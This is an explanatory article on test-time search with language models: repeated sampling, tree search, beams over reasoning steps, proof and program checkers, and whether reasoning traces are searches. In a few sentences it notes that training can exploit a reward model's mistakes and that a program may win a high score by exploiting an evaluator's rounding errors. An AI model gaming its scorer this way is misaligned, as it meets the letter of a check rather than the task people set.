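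More training data for the reward model also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. The experiments barely distinguish growth proportional to √log M from growth proportional to log M, but both imply steeply diminishing returns.

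### Changing what the model proposes

Sampling with a verifier or reward model is non-adaptive generate-and-test search, like drawing 100 expressions for the number puzzle and checking them. The proposals come entirely from what the model learned in training, given the prompt and decoding settings. The loss of diversity in post-training therefore matters for this kind of search. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that single-attempt accuracy and coverage at large k can move in opposite directions.

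A second model can add different answers, though models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B raised success on MATH by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the two models' failures were independent.

Developers can also train a model for repeated sampling. If p is the model's chance of solving a question in one attempt, pass@N increases with p at a rate of N(1 − p)^(N−1). With 100 attempts, this rate is almost zero for a question the model already solves half the time, so *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) shifts training towards questions the model seldom solves. For Mistral-7B on MATH, training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%.

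In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to suggest approaches to a larger one, which they left unchanged. For each problem, the 7-billion-weight small model lists up to ten concepts, such as using a tree diagram or tracking the transitions between states. The 32-billion-weight model then makes 128 attempts, divided among the concepts. In training, the small model's reward was the success rate of its best concept.

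An earlier version of the idea prompted a model for concepts without training it. Labiad and colleagues reproduced that version and found that most of its advantage over ordinary sampling disappeared when ordinary sampling used less restrictive settings (temperature raised from 0.8 to 1.0, and top-p from 0.5 to 0.95). They kept these settings for their own comparison, on 1,000 problems that the large model had failed to solve in any of 128 earlier attempts.

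| Source of the concepts | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary repeated sampling) | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints | 22.6% |
| Trained 7B model, concepts for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Trained 7B model | 39.2% |

Ordinary sampling solved 19% of these problems on a fresh set of attempts, so 128 failures in a row don't show that p is zero. The poor result with mismatched concepts suggests that most of the gain came from relevant ideas rather than just from varying the prompt. The trained model also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in its training, raising pass@128 from 26.2% to 34.3%. These figures measure only coverage, so a system would still need a way to identify the correct answers.

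The method is still non-adaptive at inference, because the small model lists its concepts before any answer is graded. Grading shaped those concepts during training, when each problem in a batch required 1,024 answers from the large model and 1,024 calls to a judge. Labiad and colleagues estimate that after training, listing the concepts adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed for the 128 attempts.

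## Tree search and search against an outside checker

Repeated sampling checks only complete answers, so a single attempt must get every step right. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model writes the right next step one time in ten. A complete answer is then right about once in ten billion attempts. If a scorer could recognise each right step as soon as the model wrote it, tree search would need about ten samples per step, or about a hundred in all.

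In tree search, the program has the model propose several next steps for a partial solution, scores the results, prunes those that look hopeless and continues from the best. When a branch has no promising continuations left, the program can backtrack to an earlier point and try another step. The search depends heavily on how well the scorer judges unfinished work. A scorer that keeps the right path 90% of the time at each step will have lost it by the tenth step in about 65% of cases.

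### Tree of Thoughts on the number puzzle

In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues used one language model as both generator and scorer, with an ordinary program running the search. A "thought" is a piece of text short enough that the model can produce varied versions of it and long enough that the model can judge it. In the number puzzle, each thought is one equation.

With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program first prompts the model for possible opening moves. The model might generate 4 + 9 = 13, 10 − 4 = 6 and 13 − 9 = 4, which leave 10, 13, 13; 6, 9, 13; and 4, 4, 10. The program then prompts the model separately to try a few combinations of each set of remaining numbers and rate its chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It repeats this three times for each set, combines the ratings into a score and keeps the five best sets. Accurate ratings would eliminate 10, 13, 13 and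 keep the other two, which both lead to a solution. From 4, 4, 10 the model might generate 4 + 4 = 8, a dead end, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6 to be multiplied to make 24 in the next round.

Yao and colleagues ran this procedure with GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 of the harder puzzles in their collection. They compared it with asking for the answer directly and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate equations before its answer.

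| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, one sample | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought, one sample | 4.0% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote over 100 samples | 9.0% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 samples correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first equation, and a model writing straight through could not undo it. The 49% figure assumes a perfect check on the 100 answers, while Tree of Thoughts chose its path using only GPT-4's own judgement, so the comparison understates the benefit of the tree in that respect. However, it may also understate the tree's cost. Yao and colleagues report 5,500 generated tokens and $0.74 per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts, against 6,700 tokens and $0.47 for the 100 samples. At the prices that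 fit the other methods, 5,500 tokens would have cost about half of $0.74, so the tree may have used more tokens than reported. GPT-4 also predates models trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about current models.

Small crosswords, with five words across and five down, gave a better test of pruning and backtracking. The program filled in the most promising word first, and backtracked whenever GPT-4 judged that one of the remaining clues had become impossible. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. The share of correct words fell to 20% without backtracking and to 41.5% without pruning. But pruning removed some correct solutions, because GPT-4 mistook rare words such as "agend" for errors. Without pruning, the search found full solutions to three puzzles that the pruned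 search had missed, although it usually failed to pick them as its final output.

### Monte Carlo tree search

When Tree of Thoughts keeps the five best partial solutions at each step, anything it drops is gone for good. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, keeps the whole tree and decides again in every round where to look next. Each round has four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position it hasn't explored.
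2. Expansion: it adds possible next moves from that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: a value model estimates the chance of success from there, or the program plays on to the end and checks the result.
4. Backup: the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path that led there.

AlphaZero's selection score for a move a is, in slightly simplified form,

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

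Q(a) is the average result so far from move a, P(a) is the probability the trained network gives it, n(a) is the number of rounds in which the search has tried it, and N is the sum of n over all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has tried less often.

Suppose the network gives 4 + 9 a probability of 0.5, 10 − 4 a probability of 0.3 and 13 − 9 a probability of 0.2. After nine rounds, the search has tried 4 + 9 three times with an average result of 0.1, 10 − 4 four times with an average of 0.5, and 13 − 9 twice with an average of 0.6. With c = 1, their scores are 0.475, 0.68 and 0.8, so the next round explores 13 − 9, even though the network gave it the lowest probability. If the new evaluation is 0.9, the average for 13 − 9 rises to 0.7 and the search explores it again. The score for 4 + 9 also rises slowly as N grows, so the search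 would eventually try that move again.

Tree search over text requires deciding what counts as a move. If each token is a move, the tree is extremely deep. Many systems therefore treat a sentence or a reasoning step as one move, which makes the tree shallower but gives each position a vast number of possible moves. The program samples a few and ignores the rest.

### Why DeepSeek dropped it

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing the reasoning model R1, and they list it among their failures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that the program could search over them. A value model guided the search for answers to a set of questions. The researchers then trained both models on the answers it found and repeated the cycle, hoping each model would improve the other.

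Text has a far larger search space than chess, so the number of extensions at each node was capped, and the search could then get stuck on a mediocre path. The value model was also hard to train. Because it guided every step, its errors affected everything the search produced and carried over into the next round of training.

Even at a branching factor of 1.2 effective options per token, the figure Yang and colleagues gave for post-trained Llama models, a reasoning step of 100 tokens has about 80 million effective versions. Many of them express the same idea in different words, so there are far fewer distinct ideas, but a search over text can't easily tell which versions are duplicates.

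DeepSeek's researchers rejected process reward models for R1's training on similar grounds. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected large-scale training to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1's training instead sampled 16 complete answers per question and, for reasoning problems, checked them with fixed rules.

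Their experience counts against using tree search to improve a model over repeated rounds of training. It is much weaker evidence against using tree search at inference, where they say it can improve performance with a value model trained beforehand. They give no measurements for the failed attempt, so a better value model or more computation might have changed the outcome. *DeepSearch* (2025) later reported gains from using Monte Carlo tree search while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

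### Step-level beams and the scorer's errors

A step-level beam is a simpler way to search over reasoning. It works like beam search in translation, except that each extension is a whole reasoning step and the score usually comes from a process reward model. Dalal and colleagues tested widths from one to four. At width k, the program generates k continuations of each of k partial solutions, then keeps the k of the resulting k² candidates whose latest steps score highest. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

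| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, own perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, own perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

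Widening the beam helped only with the process reward model, and more than half of each model's improvement came from increasing the width from one to two. Accuracy was highest at width four. Dalal and colleagues didn't test wider beams because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on one GPU, so the width at which a process reward model stops helping is unknown. They also compared the beams only with single samples, so a majority vote over the same number of attempts might have done as well.

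Dalal and colleagues explain the failures by noting that a larger pool gives the scorer more chances to make a large mistake. If its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest overestimate among 3 wrong candidates averages about 0.85σ, and the largest among 15 averages about 1.7σ. A single correct candidate's score has no such upward bias. They approximate the bias for a pool of n candidates as σ√(2 log(n − 1)), and they set their limit on the number of useful candidates where this equals the correct candidate's quality advantage. The approximation is too high for small pools (it gives 2.3σ for 15 wrong candidates), which makes the limit stricter than it should be.

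As with best-of-n sampling, random errors of this kind can't explain why accuracy fell below that of a single sample. The drops in accuracy for Llama and Mistral suggest that perplexity systematically favours some wrong steps, perhaps because predictable text scores well whether or not it is true.

When Mistral answered high-school biology questions, the candidates' scores were often close. In one case, the program scored a path to the wrong answer at −3.0405 and a path to the right answer at −3.0496, and chose the wrong one. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that the single sample got right and the widest beam got wrong, and found that the beam's answers consistently had better scores than the single sample's. This is weak evidence about the cause of the mistakes, because a procedure that selects for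 good scores would usually show the same pattern on its correct answers.

A model's own probabilities can sometimes be useful for scoring steps. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, searched over blocks of tokens and scored partial answers by their probability. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, solved 32.6% of MATH-500 problems with ordinary sampling and 57.0% with this search. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised its score to 50.8% without search. A post-trained mathematics model from DeepSeek scored about the same with low temperature (43.6%) as with beam search (43.2%). Selecting for probability seems to help most when a model's distribution is still broad, and Dalal and colleagues used models that post-training had already narrowed.

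Tan and colleagues then computed each partial answer's log-probability twice, once after a sentence introducing an example of excellent reasoning and once after a sentence introducing an example of wrong reasoning. They added a multiple of the difference to the usual score. With the better of two settings for that multiple, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.0% of the problems. With the same setting, it scored 23.5% on hard science questions, below the 28.8% it scored with low-temperature sampling.

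### Proofs checked by Lean

Proof checkers and program tests apply fixed rules, so plausible wording doesn't sway their results as it can a learned scorer's. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. At each step of a proof, it lists the statements still to prove, and a command called a tactic changes that list. For example, one tactic splits a claim about all whole numbers into a base case and an inductive step. Lean rejects a tactic that breaks the rules and otherwise returns the new list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

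Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, searches over these tactics. A network proposes them and estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both outputs. Lean checks whether each tactic is legal and whether the proof is finished, but only the network estimates whether an unfinished proof is promising. Even with a perfect checker, a search can spend most of its compute on legal steps that don't lead to a proof.

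AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Some took up to three days. While working on the problems, the system also generated variations of them, tried to prove these variations, and trained on the proofs it found. Its results steered later proposals both by directing the search to better branches and by changing the weights, so these runs combined inference and training.

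### Programs scored by an evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, another program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. The models receive earlier programs with their scores and write edits. The system runs the edited versions, stores them with their results, and builds later prompts from stored programs that scored well or add variety. These new prompts change the probabilities of the next proposals, while the models' weights stay fixed.

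One search produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind also ran the system without this feedback, giving the models the same starting program every time. The system did worse on matrix multiplication and on a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one. Sampling and checking continued in these runs, so the worse results are good evidence that adapting to earlier results mattered on those tasks.

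A checker guarantees only that an output meets the specification its user wrote. Lean can confirm a proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the original question, and an evaluator that uses approximate arithmetic might give a high score to a program that exploits rounding errors.

### Two OpenAI efforts in mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start under a smooth outside force. In October it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work behind the proof, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the October release.

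| | Navier–Stokes | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | Several, then mainly one | About 4,000 |
| Agents | About 10,000 at once in the successful group | Mostly one per problem |
| Reported computation | 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result |
| Sharing between agents | Within groups, and between groups through new prompts | None reported for most results |
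| Lean proofs | Complete, written after the agents found the proof | Complete for 42% |

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof received this guidance. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

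Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI says its mathematicians made some of the main search decisions, such as which problem to concentrate on after the Euler result. The overall search was adaptive, since intermediate results changed both what the agents worked on and what their prompts contained. Much less is public about how the agents within a group proposed, compared and abandoned ideas. Lean checked the finished argument in a further 17 hours, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it checked individual steps during the search, as it does in AlphaProof.

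The run was also expensive. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI hasn't published a run with fewer agents or without the shared ideas, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the organisation and how much from a stronger model.

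According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, most of the October results came from a single prompt each. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that most results followed one fixed procedure, but some did not, including the work on the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

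Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of computation amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens, and conclude that these results didn't use swarms of 10,000 agents. That follows, since even 20 million tokens is 6,500 times less than the Navier–Stokes effort used. But the results could still have involved a great deal of search. One agent can try several approaches, run programs and start again after a failure, and a service can answer a single prompt by generating several attempts in parallel and choosing among them. The three-hour average also covers only the results OpenAI reported. If the unsuccessful problems took as long, the total was about 32 hours of computation per reported result.

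OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports the company's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to the article, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat that description as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how the model produced the proofs, which a Lean check can't reveal. Even if the description is accurate, the October release doesn't show that the 10,000 agents were unnecessary, because the problems differed and OpenAI hasn't reported trying both methods on the same problem.

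### What the model still has to supply

Tree of Thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search, step-level beams, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are all fully adaptive searches, because the scores of earlier candidates change which candidates come next. A trained model still proposes the candidates, and their quality can matter more than the quality of the scoring. Yao and colleagues tested this on the number puzzle by combining GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, Tree of Thoughts solved 19% of the puzzles. Using GPT-4 only as the judge raised this to 31%, while using it only to propose moves raised it to 64%.

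The ten-step solution at the start of this section needed about a hundred draws with a perfect scorer. If the model wrote one of those steps one time in a million instead of one time in ten, the search would need about a million draws to find that step, however good the scorer was. To make such a step more likely, a system has to change the prompt, as AlphaEvolve does with its earlier programs and OpenAI did with the Euler result, or change the weights, as AlphaProof did during the Olympiad.

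## Whether a chain of thought is a search

Tree of Thoughts uses an outside program to run its search, but a reasoning model answering on its own has no such program. It writes one token at a time, as it would for a one-line reply, and may write tens of thousands before its final answer. Any search it does in text, and not only in its activations, must happen within that one sequence.

An invented trace for the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 might read:

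> Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13. 13 + 13 − 10 = 16, and 13 × 13 is far too big, so this is a dead end. Going back and taking 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. 4 × 4 + 10 = 26, which is too high, but 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

Such a trace counts as an adaptive search if the verdict on 4 + 9 helps to cause the move to 13 − 9. The text returns to the opening numbers, but the decoding program never goes back, so the failed attempt stays in the context and can affect the probability of everything after it. The case for calling this a search rests on that influence. Independent answers all come from the same distribution, whereas the second attempt in a trace comes from

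p(attempt 2 | prompt, attempt 1, verdict on attempt 1)

which can favour moves the model hasn't tried yet.

### Search written out as text

Language models can learn to produce such text from records of real searches. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a version of the number puzzle in which the target varies. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 problems and recorded the states each one visited, including dead ends. Only about 57% of these records reached the target. A model with 250 million weights, trained from scratch on the records, solved 51.27% of new problems. The same kind of model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%, even though its training data contained a solution to every problem.

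The records listed the current numbers, the moves and the returns to earlier states, but left out the scores that had guided the search. The trained model therefore had to rank the options itself, and no outside program kept track of which numbers remained. So a network can do something very like a search while writing from left to right. The experiment is weaker evidence that searching is the better use of computation, because a record of a search is much longer than a solution.

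Reinforcement learning can strengthen the same habits without search records. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, each with 3 billion weights, identically on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. The researchers used another model to look for four patterns in the text: verification (checking results), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's text showed all four more often than Llama's even before training.

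After fine-tuning on example traces containing these patterns, Llama reached Qwen's level with reinforcement learning. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so longer outputs alone don't explain the improvement. When the examples included all four patterns, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common and the other two rarer. We would expect this if verification and backtracking help a model reach correct answers, but the result concerns their average effect on learning and doesn't show what the outcome of any one check does in a finished trace.

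Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing verdicts such as "too high". It tried one combination after another until one worked. If it still checked its results, it no longer did so in words, and counting checking phrases would not detect those checks.

### Traces that help without searching

A chain of thought could be a search even though, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it is still one sample from a trained distribution. A chess program's log is also a single sequence, and a model that worked out each entry in such a log from the earlier ones would be doing the program's search. The more serious objection is that a model can learn where words like "wait" and "alternatively" usually appear without learning to do what they describe.

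Counting those words is a poor test. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed list of them only to compare experimental conditions, because nobody had checked the counts against hand-labelled revisions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing an opening word, such as "Let" or "To", could switch models trained on other models' outputs between straight-line reasoning and backtracking. The style they used correlated with irrelevant wording and not with the structure of the problem, so a model may start to backtrack even when the problem doesn't call for it.

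Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied traces that a program can check line by line. They trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always extends the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. The researchers also built a "swapped" training set, which paired each maze and its correct path with the A* trace of a different maze. The table gives each model's results on new mazes of the type it trained on.

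| Maze type | Traces in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0% | – |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Models that wrote traces about a different maze did at least as well as models that wrote traces about the maze they were solving, so the search described in those unrelated traces can't be what found the path. Reinforcement learning also improved answers without improving traces. Over 140 steps, the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, while the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

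The mismatch between valid traces and correct answers is weaker evidence than the swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker rejects a trace for a single illegal step among thousands of tokens, but a search with one such error can still reach a correct answer. On familiar corridor mazes, almost every correct path had a valid trace. The mismatch appeared in a separate experiment on mazes that needed longer traces than any in training. There, the model found only 16.2% of paths, and about half of those had valid traces.

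The swapped traces show that a trace can help without being a search, at least in small models that learned by imitation. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. But the placeholder tokens in the Countdown experiment gave no such benefit, so irrelevant text doesn't always help. The maze results also don't measure how often an ordinary reasoning trace is irrelevant to its answer.

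### Repeated and forgotten attempts

Other researchers accept that reasoning models explore and ask how well they do it. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a goal and visits no unnecessary states. They found many violations. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

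Small gaps in exploration matter more as problems get deeper. Suppose a solver works through a tree of two-way choices of depth d, and at each level keeps a branch it needs with probability q. If the tree contains m solutions, Lu and colleagues put the chance of finding at least one at

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the solver's success rate is 99% at depth 10 but 38% at depth 30, so it would look nearly perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems. The main test asked six models for every distinct ordering of a list, and all six gave a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew. The models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the sizes at which they failed are out of date.

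A chain of thought can wander and still be a search, just as a person who looks in the same drawer twice is still looking for the keys. Efficiency is not part of the three-part test. The test requires verdicts to decide what the model keeps, extends or returns, and some traces do not meet this requirement.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, rebuilt traces from Qwen3-8B as trees. A model labelled each step as, for example, deriving a result, checking it or closing a branch, and a program then compared the step with everything established before it to determine whether the current branch could still succeed. On the 24 puzzle, logic puzzles and planning problems, about half of the switches that would be flagged as premature based on wording such as "alternatively" left a branch that could no longer succeed. This is modest evidence for an adaptive search, because where most branches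 could not succeed, even a model that switched at random would usually leave one of them.

The model's checks often had little effect. They caught fewer than a third of its impossible steps, and repeating a check changed the verdict less than 5% of the time. The model sometimes went back into a branch it had rejected, usually one that really was dead. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failed traces had already reached a complete correct solution, which the model then left and seldom returned to. Those traces contained a winning candidate that no verdict protected. (The tree-building is imperfect. Expert annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported steps that Li and colleagues' method flagged, but only 32% of the supposedly premature switches.)

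### What it takes to learn from failed attempts

Wolf and colleagues worked out when a model that keeps its failures in the context should need fewer attempts than one that samples afresh. In their model of the process, a solution has at most n steps, with at most W options at each. They assume that after any correct beginning, the probability of a correct next step is at least γ, which may be tiny but not zero. After each failed attempt, a "reflection" names one step as wrong, and the model lowers that step's logit:

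new logit = original logit − η × (number of times reflection has named the step)

Suppose the correct step has a probability of 0.001 and a single wrong step has the remaining 0.999. With η = 1, each rejection divides the odds of the wrong step by e, or about 2.7. After seven rejections, the correct step has a probability of about 52%. Independent sampling needs roughly 700 draws for an even chance of producing the correct step at least once.

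The size of the gain depends on which step the reflection names. In the number puzzle, ruling out 4 + 9 as an opening removes 108 lines of play, while ruling out the last step of one attempt removes a single line. Wolf and colleagues assume that once a mistake has recurred m times, reflection names the earliest wrong step with probability at least r. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is then, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, at most

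nWm + (nW / rη) · log(1/γ) + (1/r²) · log(1/δ)

This grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number of independent samples needed can grow exponentially.

The advantage disappears if reflection flags errors too late. Wolf and colleagues prove that if it flags only steps in the second half of a 40-step attempt until it has eliminated them all, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for the first million attempts. With ten options per step, even flagging an error up to two steps late multiplies the main term of the bound by 111. Rewarding steps that look right is also risky, because raising the probability of a wrong step makes a correct solution less likely.

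Real models meet these conditions only in part. When researchers planted an error in a chain of arithmetic, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct often identified the exact step and only occasionally named a much later one. Finding such errors is easier than what most searches require. The opening 4 + 9 = 13, for example, is correct arithmetic and is a mistake only because no later steps can make 24. Finding early mistakes seems to matter in practice, since *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) traces errors to a few early points where the model's next-token entropy jumps.

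The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues looked for loops in which models do this in failed attempts at the AIME 2025 problems. With greedy decoding, 83% of the failed traces from a model with 1.5 billion weights contained such a loop, compared with 44% for a 14-billion-weight model. Top-p sampling lowered these figures to 48% and 28%. The theorem therefore describes what a good reflective search could achieve, but does not cover many actual failures.

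### One long trace or many short ones

Wolf and colleagues count attempts, but an attempt inside a long trace takes more computation than a separate one. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for a trace grows roughly with the square of its length. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation on Countdown and hard Sudoku, puzzles whose answers are easy to check. One model learned from full search records and backtracked within a single trace. The other learned only from successful paths and drew many independent solutions, and it counted as successful if any of them was right.

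Independent sampling outperformed backtracking on Countdown at every budget, but backtracking did better on Sudoku. The Countdown result qualifies the earlier *Stream of Search* result, because a model trained only on solutions can overtake one that searches when it can use the same amount of computation for extra attempts.

The backtracking model had copied the faults of its training records. It tended to reach many dead ends on the same problems where the original search program had, while the other model solved most problems within ten attempts. Increasing the size from 3 million to 144 million weights improved independent sampling on Countdown but didn't help the backtracking model. Sudoku is different because about 60 of its 81 cells start empty. An independent attempt must fill them all correctly, which becomes less likely with each additional cell, so being able to repair a partial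 solution helps more.

Writing out every step was also wasteful. When Qin and colleagues cut one intermediate step from the Countdown records, the backtracking model did about as well as independent sampling. The model could apparently do part of the computation without writing it out.

Reinforcement learning changed the comparison again. The backtracking model's accuracy on Countdown rose to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the program it had learned from, and it began to solve a different set of problems. The other model's first-attempt accuracy rose sharply to about 42%, but its solutions became less varied and extra samples stopped helping. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and each learned a single puzzle. The results show that neither method is better in general, but they don't show which is better for a large model on mathematics or code.

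### Changing the trace

Researchers can test whether a particular rejected attempt influenced what came next by editing the trace partway through and letting the model continue from there. Comparisons of accuracy don't show this. If the rejected attempts had no influence, removing them would make no difference to how the model continues.

Wolf and colleagues cut traces at regular intervals and sampled many completions from each point. In successful traces, the share of correct completions usually climbed towards 100%, with some reversals. In failed traces, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most passages of self-correction changed the share only slightly, some reduced it, and a few raised it a great deal. The written text therefore clearly affects the outcome, though a typical "wait" does little to improve it.

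In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) deleted failed branches from 80 traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. All the traces had ended in wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. The researchers cut each trace just after a failed branch and had the model continue eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

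| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

In these experiments, failed attempts made the models' later reasoning worse. In a well-run search, finding a dead end helps because it leaves fewer places to look. These models did better with no record of the dead end, and a brief note that a branch had failed was no better than no record. Feng and colleagues conclude that the abandoned text biases later exploration even after the model has backtracked.

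The choice of traces probably exaggerates the harm. A trace that ended in a wrong answer is more likely than most to contain something misleading, so deleting almost any long stretch of it might help. Removing failed branches from successful traces, or equally long passages of ordinary progress, would show how much of the effect is specific to failed attempts. The experiment does show that rejected branches have some influence.

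von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did the reverse and inserted mistakes. They used problems that all nine of their models could already solve, interrupted each trace at one of five points, and added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or other disruptions. The models then continued from the damaged text eight times. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the right answer, although smaller models and early disruptions did worse.

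The disruptions often triggered expressions of doubt, and random or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the trace. Recovery alone could mean that the models ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again from the start, but these changes look like responses to an error. A search needs its verdicts to affect what it does next in this way. It's also possible that a model that can easily solve the problem can recover from any disruption.

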